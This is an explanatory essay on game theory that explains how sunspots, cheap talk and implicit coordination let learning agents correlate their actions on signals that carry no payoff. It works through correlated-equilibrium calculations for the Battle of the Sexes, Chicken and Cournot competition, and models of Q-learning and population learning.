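# From Sunspots to Cheap Talk to Implicit Coordination: How Learning Agents Correlate Their Behaviour on Signals That Carry No Payoff

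## Games, signals and learning agents: the background

A coordination problem arises when one agent's best choice depends on what another agent does at the same time, and more than one combination of choices would work. Two people who want to spend an evening together face this problem, as do two firms that must settle on a common technical standard. Agents can solve it by tying their choices to something that has no bearing on what they earn, such as a coin toss they both see, a remark, or the memory of who gave way last time. People do this, and so do some simple computer programs that start out knowing nothing about each other. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied this under different names, but most of their results rest on a few ideas from game theory.

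### One game, three equilibria

A game consists of a set of agents, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each agent at every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that agent; in experiments it usually stands for money. A strategy is an agent's complete rule for choosing an action. It can be a single action, a random mixture of actions, or a rule that depends on something the agent sees first ("play C if the coin lands heads").

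The Battle of the Sexes is the standard example of a coordination problem in which the players' interests partly conflict. In the usual story, which Farrell and Rabin (1996) retell in *Cheap Talk*, a couple at separate workplaces must each choose between the opera and a prize fight. Both would rather be together than apart, but they disagree about where. In the version below, the two actions are labelled C and D, and each cell gives agent 1's payoff and then agent 2's.

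| | Agent 2 plays C | Agent 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays C** | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays D** | 0, 0 | 3, 9 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Both agents playing C is a Nash equilibrium. Agent 2 would prefer that they both play D, but if it switches to D alone, its payoff falls from 3 to 0. Both agents playing D is also an equilibrium, with the roles reversed. These equilibria are strict, meaning that any agent who deviates alone gets a lower payoff.

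The game also has an equilibrium in which both agents randomise. Suppose agent 2 plays C with probability q. Agent 1 then earns an average of 9q from C and 3(1 − q) from D, and is willing to mix only if the two are equal, which happens at q = 1/4. By the same calculation, agent 1 must play C with probability 3/4. Each agent therefore plays its own favourite three times out of four and earns 2.25 on average, less than the 3 it would get if both always played the other agent's favourite. The two choose the same action in only 37.5% of rounds. In 56.25% of rounds, each plays its own favourite and both get nothing.

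They could do a little better by each tossing a private fair coin. They would then match half the time and earn 3 each on average, and no other independent mixing that treats the two alike earns more. But against a partner who tosses a coin, agent 1 earns 4.5 on average from C and 1.5 from D, so it would switch to C for good. Agent 2 would switch to D by the same reasoning, and they would never match again.

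Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, attributes the essential difficulty of this game to its symmetry, which the labels C and D hide. Renaming the actions "insist" and "yield" shows that the two agents are in the same position, but coordinate only if one insists and the other yields. Nothing in the game determines which agent does which, so agents with no common history are likely to fail to coordinate.

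Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016), in *Coordination via correlation*, tested this game with the same payoffs on students in Hong Kong. Without any aid to coordination, students who met a randomly drawn partner in each of 60 rounds chose the same action as their partner 54.8% of the time, compared with 86.9% for students who kept one partner throughout. The randomly matched students still coordinated more often than the 37.5% expected in the mixed equilibrium, but the experimenters drew partners from within groups of six, so a habit could spread through a group. In one group, the pairs both chose the first action in 83.9% of rounds and never both chose the other. Such a habit is a convention, a pattern that each agent follows because it expects the others to, even though another pattern would have worked as well.

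### Where the signal comes from

Suppose both agents watch the same fair coin, which has no effect on their payoffs, and play C on heads and D on tails. Their actions always match, and each earns 6 on average, twice the most they could get by randomising independently in a way that treats both equally. Neither gains by disobeying the coin, because the other will play C on heads and D on tails. This is a correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint actions such that an agent told only its own action never gains by disobeying if the others obey. In general, this condition is a set of inequalities, one for each instruction and each way of disobeying it.

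Players can also correlate their behaviour on signals other than the coin. It helps to sort these signals by source, which may be nature, an agent who chooses a message, or neither.

In economics, a sunspot is a random signal from nature that agents can observe but not control, and that affects no payoff. The name is a joking reference to William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who tried to link business cycles to spots on the sun. Jevons thought solar activity might affect the harvest by changing the weather. A sunspot in the modern sense has no such physical effect and matters only because people expect it to. A signal is public if every agent sees it, like a coin tossed in plain view. A private signal reaches only one agent, but it can still be useful if it is correlated with what the others see.

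If an agent produces the signal on purpose, it is cheap talk. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, describes this as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable communication, and studies it in a game with the payoff pattern of the Battle of the Sexes. Farrell and Rabin point out that talk can affect payoffs indirectly, because listeners respond to it and their responses affect payoffs. How much a message can convey depends on how far the speaker's and the listener's interests agree. Even when their interests are identical, there is always a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and listeners ignore them. Neither side has a reason to change, since the speaker gains nothing by choosing messages carefully if they are ignored, and the listener gains nothing by attending to uninformative messages.

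Implicit coordination relies only on past play or shared origins, with no outside signal or message channel. Two agents who matched on C yesterday may return to C today, or they may take turns, playing C, then D, then C. Turn-taking gives each of them 6 on average, as much as the coin does, and many of the fixed pairs that Duffy and colleagues observed took turns. Two copies of one program may choose alike without ever having interacted, but in this game that helps only if they choose by label, for example by both picking C. If each copy picks its own favourite, they never match.

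Tacit collusion is implicit coordination that raises the agents' payoffs at a third party's expense, as when sellers keep prices high without communicating. In *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, Green, Marshall and Marx (2013) ask when firms could reach collusive profits without communicating and when they would need to communicate. Experimenters can separate the two cases by allowing or preventing chat. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021), for example, treats cooperation without chat as implicit and cooperation with chat as explicit.

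Farrell and Rabin are surprised by the attention that game theorists give to tacit coordination, because small groups of people with a coordination problem usually can talk and will. This seems right for couples planning an evening out. The argument is weaker for competing sellers, because antitrust law discourages them from discussing prices, and it does not apply to programs that cannot send messages.

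These categories overlap slightly. Farrell and Rabin note that two players without a coin can simulate a coin toss by talking. Each says "odd" or "even", and they play one equilibrium if the words match and the other if they differ. As long as one of them picks at random, the result is a fair toss that neither controls, so cheap talk has produced something very like a sunspot. Turn-taking is also a borderline case, since a pair that plays C in odd rounds and D in even ones is in a sense following the clock. It still belongs under implicit coordination, because the pair had to work out from its own past moves who goes first.

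Researchers often measure whether agents use a signal by mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information between the coin and either agent's action is one bit for the pair that follows the fair coin, because seeing the coin removes all uncertainty about the action, and zero for a pair that ignores it.

### How the agents learn

Equilibrium analysis identifies patterns of behaviour that would be stable once reached, but it does not explain how agents reach them. Researchers try to explain this by studying learning agents, which are people or programs that change their behaviour in response to the payoffs they have received or could have received.

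A learner that treats its partner as part of the surroundings faces a fixed problem only while the partner's behaviour stays fixed. If both are learning, each one's problem changes as the other learns. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, adds that in games where all agents share a single payoff, a central planner who picks everyone's actions has no coordination problem. When several combinations of actions are equally good, the planner simply takes one, whereas separate learners must somehow arrive at the same one. In the Battle of the Sexes, the agents also disagree about which combination to choose.

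**Q-learning.** A Q-learning agent keeps a table with an estimate of what each action is worth. After each payoff it moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards what it just received:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff − old estimate)

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 1, each estimate depends only on the last payoff; when α is near 0, it averages over many past payoffs. Suppose α = 0.1 and both agents start with all estimates at zero, choosing at random when estimates tie. A mismatch gives a payoff of zero and leaves the estimates unchanged. Eventually the agents match, say on C. Agent 1's estimate for C rises to 0.9 and agent 2's to 0.3. Both now rate C above D and keep playing it, so a chance match in an early round has broken the symmetry and started a convention. *Learning to Coordinate* (Lee-Penagos, 2016) reports simulations consistent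 with this, in which simple adaptive agents playing the Battle of the Sexes coordinated without any external signal, often in complex ways.

An agent that observes something before acting keeps a separate row of estimates for each thing it might observe. It can learn to follow a sunspot with one row per face of a coin, to respond to talk with one row per message, and to take turns with one row per outcome of the previous round. The agent updates its estimates the same way in every case, except that when its action affects the next situation, it adds to the payoff a discounted estimate of the best it can get from there.

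*Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria* (2015) considers rules under which an agent knows nothing of previous play except its own actions and payoffs, and points out that they do not allow for correlation between the agents' strategies. Without a common input, two such learners can settle on C, as above, but they cannot reproduce the fair coin, because each makes its random choices separately.

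Exploration means trying actions that do not look best at the moment. In a common method, epsilon-greedy, the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, it takes its best-looking action 95% of the time, so two such agents settled on C match in about 90.5% of rounds. Exploration is supposed to help agents move away from poor choices, but here it helps only weakly. Agent 2, which earns 3 a round from C, will occasionally try D, but will usually earn 0 because agent 1 is still playing C. To discover that D can earn it 9, agent 2 must try D in the same round as agent 1, which happens once in 400 rounds on average.

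Exploration also affects how fast an agent learns about each action. An agent updates its estimate for an action only when it takes that action, so it learns quickly about the action it favours and slowly about the other. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) traces unplanned coordination between algorithms to these uneven learning rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each agent does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. It also shows that learning about all actions at equal rates is enough to prevent this coordination.

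In **Roth-Erev reinforcement**, named after the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev, an agent adds up the payoffs from each action instead of estimating their average. It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to these totals. If agent 1 starts with a total of 1 for each action and then earns 9 from C, its totals are 10 and 1, and it plays C next time with probability 10/11, or about 91%. Agent 2, who earned 3 from C in the same round, has totals of 4 and 1 and plays C with probability 80%. The rule needs no separate exploration rate, because any action with a positive total keeps some chance of being chosen. Learning slows as the totals grow, since another 9 hardly changes totals in the thousands, so some versions let old payoffs fade. *Outcome Selection with Algorithmic Learners* cites work by Erev and Roth from 1998 as evidence that rules with exploration and memory best approximate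 how boundedly rational people behave.

**Evolutionary copying.** Here learning happens in a population, and no individual has to learn anything. Strategies with above-average payoffs spread by reproduction or imitation, and occasional random changes, or mutations, provide exploration. Suppose one population plays the role of agent 1 and another plays the role of agent 2. For agent 2's population, C has a higher payoff than D only if more than 75% of agent 1's population plays C. For agent 1's population, the threshold is 25% of agent 2's population. These are the proportions in the mixed equilibrium, which is therefore a tipping point. If both populations shift slightly from it towards C, they move all the way to C, and likewise for D.

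People also copy each other, and the results can change over time. *From Imitation to Collusion* reports a market experiment of 1,200 periods in which subjects chose how much to produce. They did not know how payoffs were determined but could see what every rival produced and earned. Within 50 periods, output reached highly competitive levels, as imitation theory predicts. After 100 periods, it began to drop and eventually reached deeply collusive levels, a decline that an experiment of ordinary length would have missed.

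Some learning rules use regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned had it replaced one of its past actions with another. If agent 1 played D while agent 2 played C, agent 1 earned 0 but would have earned 9 by playing C. Its regret for that round is 9, and a regret-based rule makes it more likely to play C in future.

### Where the terms come from

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis gave an account of how regularities such as the meanings of words can hold without anyone having agreed to them. In 1974 Robert Aumann arrived at correlated equilibrium by dropping the standard assumption that players choose independently. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published their model of cheap talk in 1982, and David Cass and Karl Shell introduced sunspots in 1983, in a model of a whole economy. The cheap-talk model has since spread most widely; Blume, Lai and Lim (2017)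 list philosophy, linguistics, political science and theoretical biology among the fields that use it. These literatures occasionally refer to one another. *Coordination through ambiguous language* (2022), for example, interprets the information that players receive before play in an Aumann-style model as a sunspot in Cass and Shell's sense. But none of the founding works presents sunspots, cheap talk and implicit coordination as successive stages. That order joins separate literatures and does not match the dates of publication, so evidence is needed to determine whether learning agents pass from one stage to the next.

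## When a signal with no payoff can matter in equilibrium

An agent gains from following a coin flip that changes no payoff only if the others follow it too. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, worked out when such behaviour is stable. He added a random event to an ordinary game, about which agents may have different information, and looked for Nash equilibria of the enlarged game, where an agent's choice can depend on what it has seen.

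### The obedience inequalities

The idea is easiest to picture with a mediator who draws a pair of actions at random and privately tells each agent only its own action. Forges and Ray (2024), in *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'*, explain why some mediator's draw can reproduce the outcomes of any random event the agents observe. If an action is an agent's best choice after every observation that leads the agent to take it, it is also the best choice when the agent is told only the action.

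Let p(x, y) be the probability that the mediator recommends x to agent 1 and y to agent 2, and let u₁(x, y) be agent 1's payoff when they play those actions. The draw is a correlated equilibrium if, for every recommendation x and every other action x′,

Σ p(x, y) u₁(x, y) ≥ Σ p(x, y) u₁(x′, y),

where both sums run over agent 2's actions y, and if the matching condition holds for agent 2. In words: take all the occasions on which agent 1 hears x. What it earns on those occasions by playing x must be at least what it would have earned by playing x′ instead, while agent 2 went on obeying. Dividing both sides by the probability of hearing x turns them into average payoffs, which is often the easier way to check them.

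The Battle of the Sexes has two agents, two possible recommendations and one way to disobey each, so there are four conditions.

| Recommendation | Obeying is at least as good if |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 hears C | 9p(C, C) ≥ 3p(C, D) |
| Agent 1 hears D | 3p(D, D) ≥ 9p(D, C) |
| Agent 2 hears C | 3p(C, C) ≥ 9p(D, C) |
| Agent 2 hears D | 9p(D, D) ≥ 3p(C, D) |

The fair coin puts probability 1/2 on (C, C) and 1/2 on (D, D), so the right-hand sides are all zero and the conditions hold by a wide margin. Each agent earns 6 on average, against 2.25 in the mixed equilibrium, which also satisfies the conditions but with equality in all four rows. The table also shows how much mismatch is possible in equilibrium. The outcome (C, D), where both agents choose their own favourite, can occur up to three times as often as the rarer of the two matches, while (D, C) can occur at most a third as often as that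 match.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, points out that correlated equilibria are simpler to compute than Nash equilibria. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities, so any weighted average of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. Nash equilibria generally lack this property because the agents choose independently, which makes the probability of each joint outcome a product of their separate probabilities.

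### What a public signal can do

Suppose both agents see the same signal and have no other information that could link their choices. If the signal is heads, for example, each knows the rule the other follows after heads. The signal doesn't affect the payoffs, so the agents still face the original game. If neither can gain by deviating, their play after heads must be a Nash equilibrium of that game. The same is true for every other signal value that can occur.

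Conversely, if the agents play a Nash equilibrium of the game after each value of the signal, none of them gains by deviating, even if the equilibrium differs from value to value. In a game played once, a public sunspot can therefore only select among equilibria that exist without it. If the game has only one Nash equilibrium, the agents play it whatever they see. If it has several, the sunspot can matter, but the agents can also ignore it and play the same equilibrium after every value.

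This limits what a public signal can achieve. The agents' average payoffs must be an average of Nash equilibrium payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of the signal's values. In the Battle of the Sexes, this limit doesn't reduce the agents' total payoff, because no outcome gives them more than 12 between them and they always get 12 by following the coin. A fair coin splits that total evenly on average. A biased coin would be just as stable but would favour one agent.

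### What private signals add

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve (C) or drive on (D). Each would like to be the one who drives on, but if both do, they crash. Arifovic, Boitnott and Duffy, in *Learning Correlated Equilibria*, use these payoffs:

| | Agent 2 plays C | Agent 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays C** | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| **Agent 1 plays D** | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |

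The outcomes (C, D) and (D, C) are Nash equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each driver swerves with probability 3/5 and earns 5.4 on average. Both swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could get 9 instead of 7 by driving on.

A public coin flip between (C, D) and (D, C) gives each agent 6 on average. No public signal can give both agents more, because their payoffs add up to 12 in each pure equilibrium and 10.8 in the mixed one.

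Now suppose that nature draws a red, white or blue card, each with probability 1/3. Agent 1 learns only whether the card is red, and Agent 2 learns only whether it is blue. Each drives on if it learns that the card is its colour and swerves otherwise. Red leads to (D, C), white to (C, C) and blue to (C, D), so each agent earns (9 + 7 + 3)/3 = 6⅓ on average. The result is the same as if a mediator had recommended each of those pairs a third of the time.

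Neither agent has a reason to disobey. If an agent's information points to C, two of the three cards are still possible, and its partner swerves on one and drives on with the other. Swerving earns (7 + 3)/2 = 5 on average, while driving on would earn (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5. If an agent's information points to D, it knows that its partner will swerve, so it earns 9 by driving on and would earn 7 by swerving.

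If both could see the card, the arrangement would fail on white, because each would know that the other was about to swerve and would drive on. Under private information, an agent still swerves because the card may be in the other driver's favour, in which case driving on would cause a crash. The crash never happens in equilibrium, but its possibility lets the agents swerve together a third of the time. That outcome gives them a joint payoff of 14, which is how they exceed the limit of 12.

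The probability of (C, C) can be raised above one-third. An agent that hears C obeys as long as the probability of (C, C) is at most one and a half times the probability of its partner driving on while it swerves. The best equal payoffs therefore come from drawing (C, C) with probability 3/7 and each of the other two with probability 2/7, which gives both agents about 6.43. At that point an agent that hears C is exactly indifferent between swerving and driving on, so there is no safety margin.

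In the version of Chicken in Aumann's 1987 paper, the payoffs are 6 each if both agents swerve, 2 for the one who swerves and 7 for the other if only one does, and 0 each if they crash. The three equally likely private recommendations give each agent 5 on average, compared with 4⅔ from independent mixing and 4.5 from a public coin that picks between the two pure equilibria. Whether mixing or the coin is better depends on the payoffs, but private recommendations beat both in either version of the game.

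### How closely private signals must agree

In Chicken, the agents gain by sometimes receiving different signals. Often, though, different signals are just a nuisance, as when two agents watch the same event through fog and occasionally misread it. Following the signal then stops being worthwhile if they disagree too often.

Take a matching game in which two agents each earn *a* if both choose the first action, *b* if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. Each receives a signal that points to the first or second action with equal probability, and the two signals agree with probability *c*. Suppose agent 2 follows its signal.

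- If agent 1's signal points to the first action, agent 2 will choose that action with probability c. Following earns ca and switching earns (1 − c)b, so following is best if c ≥ b/(a + b).
- If agent 1's signal points to the second action, following earns cb and switching earns (1 − c)a, so following is best if c ≥ a/(a + b).

Both conditions must hold, and the one for the less valuable action is harder to meet. Following one's signal is therefore an equilibrium exactly when

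c ≥ max(a, b)/(a + b).

With a = 2 and b = 1, the signals must agree at least two-thirds of the time. If the actions are equally valuable, the threshold falls to one-half, so any positive correlation is enough. As one action becomes much more valuable than the other, the threshold approaches 1, because an agent will choose the more valuable action unless it is nearly certain that its partner has received the signal for the other one.

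The threshold can also be expressed as how accurately each agent must read the signal. If two agents independently read the same fair coin, each correctly with probability r, their readings agree with probability r² + (1 − r)². For them to agree two-thirds of the time, each agent must be right about 79% of the time. The same threshold formula applies to the Battle of the Sexes, with a = 9 and b = 3, because each agent is most tempted to ignore its signal when it points to the other's favourite. Their signals must then agree three-quarters of the time, which requires each agent to be right about 85% of the time.

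Above the threshold, a meaningless signal can hold agents in an equilibrium that is worse for both than ignoring it. With a = 2 and b = 1, two agents who follow their signals earn 1.5c each on average, which is at most 1.5. They would earn 2 each if both ignored the signals and always chose the first action. But an agent that did this while its partner followed the signal would match half the time and earn 1 on average, so above the threshold it does better to follow. In the Battle of the Sexes, by contrast, agents who follow their signals at the threshold of three-quarters earn 4.5 each, twice the mixed equilibrium payoff.

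### Games in which no signal can matter

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, signals are useless even though both agents would gain if they could commit to following one. In Aumann's (1987) version, each agent earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a lone cooperator earns 0 and its partner earns 6. If a fair coin decided which agent would cooperate alone, each would earn 3 on average, more than from mutual cooperation. But the agent told to cooperate would earn 1 instead of 0 by refusing to. Private signals do not help either. Refusing gains an agent 4 if its partner cooperates and 1 if it does not, so refusing is better whatever the agent believes its partner has heard. The only correlated equilibrium is for both to refuse every time. This result applies to a single play; when agents meet repeatedly, today's action can affect tomorrow's.

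The same reasoning applies to every game solvable by iterated strict dominance. An action is strictly dominated if some alternative earns more whatever the others do. An agent would disobey any instruction to play such an action, so no correlated equilibrium gives it positive probability. Once it is removed, other agents' actions may become dominated in the smaller game. If repeating this leaves one action for each agent, that combination is the only correlated equilibrium, and no signal of any kind can change how the agents play in equilibrium.

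*Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (Neyman, 1997) shows that a game can also have a unique correlated equilibrium without dominance if it has a potential. This is a single function of everyone's actions that rises or falls by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. If the agents choose from convex and compact sets, such as all quantities from zero to some maximum, and the potential is smooth and strictly concave, the only correlated equilibrium is the combination of actions that maximizes the potential. If the potential is concave but not strictly so, several combinations may maximize it, and signals can still determine which one the agents play.

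Suppose, for example, that two competing firms each choose a quantity, costs are zero, and the price is 12 minus total output. A firm that expects its rival to produce y maximises its profit by producing (12 − y)/2. Without signals, both produce 4 and earn 16 each, though they would earn 18 each if both produced 3. Private signals cannot get them closer to 18. If a signal changes a firm's expectation of its rival's output, the firm's best output changes by only half as much. So the spread between firm 1's highest and lowest outputs is at most half of firm 2's spread, and firm 2's is at most half of firm 1's. Both can be true only if both spreads are zero, so the firms produce 4 after every signal. Forges and Ray credit Liu with proving in 1996 that Cournot competition of this kind, with linear demand and constant marginal costs, has no correlated equilibrium except the Nash equilibrium.

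The example depends on the firms being able to vary output smoothly. If they can produce only whole units, a firm whose rival produces 5 earns 12 from producing either 3 or 4, and a firm whose rival produces 3 earns 20 from either 4 or 5. One firm producing 3 and the other 5 is then also a Nash equilibrium, though not a strict one. With more than one equilibrium available, the firms could use a sunspot, such as a coin flip, to settle which of them gets the larger share.

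If a game has a unique Nash equilibrium, public signals cannot affect equilibrium play, but private signals sometimes can, because some of these games have additional correlated equilibria. Forges and Ray mention an example by Moulin and Vial in which private signals give players higher payoffs than the game's only Nash equilibrium. Ruling out both kinds of signal requires a unique correlated equilibrium. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, provide new conditions for such uniqueness that do not require dominant strategies.

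All of these results assume that agents can disobey after hearing their instructions. Forges and Ray describe a dominance-solvable game, also from Moulin and Vial, in which the only correlated equilibrium gives each agent a payoff of 3. If the agents must decide whether to let a mediator choose for them before they know what it will recommend, both can sign up to a random draw with an average payoff of 4. An agent that stayed out while the other signed up could get at most 8/3. This is called a coarse correlated equilibrium. It fits agents who delegate to a platform or a cartel, but not agents who see a sunspot and then choose their own actions.

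### Sunspots in markets

In a market economy, the agents are consumers, and a sunspot matters if it changes what any of them consumes. Cass and Shell (1983), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, assume two goods, a finite number of risk-averse consumers and two possible states, sunspots or no sunspots. Each consumer's tastes and endowment (the goods they start with) are the same in both states. Some consumers are born before the state is known and can trade securities that pay out in only one state. Others are born afterwards, too late to insure themselves or bet.

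If everyone can trade beforehand in complete markets and agrees on the probability of sunspots, sunspots cannot matter. Suppose a consumer would get 4 units of a good with sunspots and 8 without, each with probability 1/2. A risk-averse consumer would rather have 6 for certain. Since the economy contains the same goods in both states, all consumers can move to their averages at once, and everyone whose consumption varied is better off. An equilibrium in complete markets leaves no such improvement available, so equilibrium consumption cannot depend on sunspots.

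Cass and Shell then consider an economy in which everyone is born too late to use the securities market. Sunspots can matter there if and only if the economy has at least two equilibria without them. Consumers might learn from traces in rocks whether sunspots had occurred, and expect one set of prices if they had and another if they had not. By acting on those expectations, they would make them come true. This is the condition for public signals in a game, applied to prices. The same condition applies when one consumer can trade securities beforehand and one cannot.

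The parallel with games no longer holds when two consumers can trade beforehand and one cannot. Cass and Shell construct an economy of this kind that has a single equilibrium without sunspots but also has one in which sunspots matter. A coin toss doesn't change the payoffs in a game, but here the two early consumers have traded claims on the sunspot. Their wealth when they reach the goods market therefore depends on the state, so prices there can differ between states. Maskin and Tirole (1987), in *Correlated Equilibria and Sunspots*, identify these wealth effects as the reason a signal that everyone sees can create a new equilibrium in Cass and Shell's model.

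Maskin and Tirole's own model has no securities and behaves much more like a game. Two groups of producers decide how much to work before they know the prices at which they will trade. A signal that everyone sees can only randomise among existing equilibria. Correlated signals that differ between the groups can create new equilibria, but only if at least one group works less when the price of its product rises, which is a demanding condition. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that people might tell each other what they have seen, but they answer that learning one more person's signal is worth little if each person's signal is only loosely related to everyone else's.

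Peck and Shell compared sunspot equilibrium with correlated equilibrium in 1991, using a model of markets with imperfect competition. According to Shell's survey entry *Sunspot Equilibrium* (2007), they found that sunspot equilibria in this model can reproduce every allocation that a correlated equilibrium can achieve. The reverse is not true, because sunspot equilibria also let agents transfer income between states.

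They also differ in whether the signal helps. The coin in the Battle of the Sexes prevents mismatches that would leave both players worse off. Cass and Shell's economy has no such mismatches, and a sunspot that affects the outcome only adds risk. The outcome is inefficient when judged before anyone knows the state, but Cass and Shell show that it passes a weaker test, which counts the same person born with and without sunspots as two different people. Shell notes that sunspots can help when goods are indivisible, since a lottery over who gets an item may be better than any certain allocation.

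Shell uses bank runs to illustrate how such a signal might work in practice. Depositors may rush to withdraw because they expect others to do so. They would not deposit their money if they knew a run was coming. But if a run happens only after a sunspot, and the sunspot is unlikely enough, depositing can still be worthwhile, so runs can occur in equilibrium. Shell also cites work by Gu from 2006 in which depositors receive separate but highly correlated signals. Depending on those signals, all, some or none of them run.

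Both Cass and Shell's theorem and Aumann's later work depend on shared beliefs. Cass and Shell show that if consumers disagree about the probability of sunspots, they will bet on them, so sunspots must matter even when everyone can trade. Aumann proved in 1987 that if agents start from the same probabilities over everything that might happen, including one another's choices, and each does the best it can with its own information, then their joint behaviour is a correlated equilibrium. They don't need a mediator or a coin, and they don't need to randomise. Hédoin (2016) stresses in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* that the result depends on the controversial assumption of a common prior. A learning agent that starts with a table of zeros has no beliefs about the other agents, so if it ends up obeying the inequalities, it must have learned to do so from the payoffs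 it received.

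## How learning agents come to act on a meaningless signal

A learning agent can come to follow a sunspot without modelling whether others follow it, as long as it keeps separate estimates for each value of the signal. Suppose two Q-learners see the same coin flip before each round, start with all estimates at zero and break ties at random. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same action, A or B, and 0 otherwise. After heads, they use and update only their estimates for heads, and likewise for tails, so they are in effect learning two separate games, and what happens in one does not affect what they do in the other.

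In each game, the first chance match starts a convention, as it did in the Battle of the Sexes without a signal. If the first match after heads and the first match after tails are both on A, the agents always play A and the coin has no effect. If the first match is on A after heads and on B after tails, they follow the coin from then on, although neither estimates what the other will do.

### Why an even split does not last

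The same thing happens in a large population. Suppose its members meet in random pairs after some signal value, and a share p of them chooses A. Someone who plays A earns p on average, and someone who plays B earns 1 − p. If an action's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average, then

rate of change of p = p × (p − [p² + (1 − p)²]) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This is zero at p = 0, 1/2 and 1. At exactly 1/2, both actions have the same payoff and p stays constant. At 0.51, A has a slightly higher payoff, so more members play A, which raises its payoff further. Close to 1/2, the imbalance doubles about every 1.4 units of time. At the other two points, a small deviation shrinks because the few who play the rare action rarely find a match. The population therefore ends up all playing A or all playing B, and which one is a matter of chance.

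Random switching can weaken a convention or prevent one from forming. If members also switch to the other action at random at a rate μ, the expression becomes (2p − 1)(p(1 − p) − μ). With μ = 0.05, a convention still forms, but only about 95% of members follow it. With μ above 1/4, the even split becomes stable and no convention forms.

Now suppose the signal has k values, and behaviour after each value starts from an even split between A and B and settles independently. The agents settle on A after every value with probability (1/2)^k, and on B after every value with the same probability, so all the values lead to the same action with probability 2^(1−k). This is 1/2 for two values and 1/8 for four, so with four values behaviour comes to depend on the signal seven times out of eight.

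Once the agents have a convention for each value of the signal, they earn 1 in every round, which is no more than they would earn by always playing A. A researcher who found a full bit of mutual information between a coin and the agents' actions would still not know whether the coin had helped them.

In the Battle of the Sexes, the same process does make the split more even. For each signal value, the agents settle on one agent's favourite outcome, so their payoffs always total 12. With a single value, one agent gets 9 and the other 3 from then on. With k equally likely values, each agent's expected average payoff is still 6, but the standard deviation across pairs falls to 3/√k, which is 1.5 for four values and 0.3 for a hundred.

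If one action is better for both agents, the result depends on the learning rule. Suppose matching on A gives each agent a payoff of 2 and matching on B gives each a payoff of 1. In the population model, the tipping point moves from 1/2 to 1/3, so a population that starts from an even split goes to A after every signal value, and the signal no longer affects behaviour. Q-learners that start with estimates of zero can get stuck on B, because their first match on B raises its estimate and leaves the estimate for A at zero. Each signal value then has an even chance of leading them to the worse action.

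The formula 2^(1−k) assumes that learning about one value doesn't affect behaviour after the others. This is true of a table but usually not of a neural network, which uses many of the same weights for every input, so training it after one value also changes its output after others. Suppose that the initial lean towards A or B after each value is the sum of a part common to all the values and a part specific to that one, all drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution. All k leans are positive when the common part is larger than the negatives of all the specific parts. Because the distribution is symmetric, this is the probability that one particular draw is the largest of k + 1 independent draws, which is 1/(k + 1). The probability that all k leans point the same way, positive or negative, is therefore 2/(k + 1). For four values this is 40%, compared with 12.5% for the table.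 A network will also tend to behave more similarly after 7 and 8 if it receives the signal as a single number than if each value has a separate input.

### Learning to believe in sunspots

In a market, a signal can affect outcomes by changing people's forecasts, even if nobody is trying to match anyone else. Michael Woodford showed this in 1990 in an overlapping-generations model, in which young and old people trade and today's outcome depends on what people expect to happen tomorrow. *Stable near-rational sunspot equilibria* (Evans and McGough, 2019) summarises the result. The sunspot moves between a finite number of states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. If people think the sunspot might help them forecast and they update from experience, the economy converges to an equilibrium in which it does.

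A simplified version has two sunspot states. Let y be the distance of some economic variable, such as a price, from a steady state, a level at which it would stay if everyone expected it to. Near that level, today's y equals β times the y that people expect for tomorrow. People keep an average of the y they have seen in each state. Each time a state occurs, they move its average part of the way towards the new observation, in steps that shrink as observations accumulate. They forecast tomorrow's y by weighting the two averages by the probabilities of tomorrow's states.

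Let λ be the probability of staying in state 1 plus the probability of staying in state 2, minus 1. It measures how persistent the sunspot is, and equals 1 if the sunspot never changes state and −1 if it always does. If the two averages differ by d, the forecasts in the two states differ by λd, and the outcomes differ by βλd. When βλ is greater than 1, the outcomes differ by more than the averages did, so updating widens the gap, and when βλ is less than 1, the gap closes.

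Suppose β is −2, as might happen if people work less when they expect a higher return, and that the sunspot switches state nine times out of ten. Then λ = −0.8 and βλ = 1.6, so a small difference between the averages grows. If instead the sunspot is a new coin toss each period, λ is zero and the difference disappears, because today's toss doesn't help predict tomorrow's. If people make the same error in both states, the outcome is on the opposite side of the steady state and pulls both averages back towards it. The steady state is therefore stable as long as people ignore the sunspot and unstable once they keep track of it, much like the even split in the matching game. The growth stops only because actual economies are not linear, and the response to expectations can weaken as the gap widens.

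This also explains why people need not believe in the sunspot at first. Their two averages can start out equal, since sampling error alone will open a small gap. But they do need to keep two averages, because someone who pools all the observations into one has no gap that could grow.

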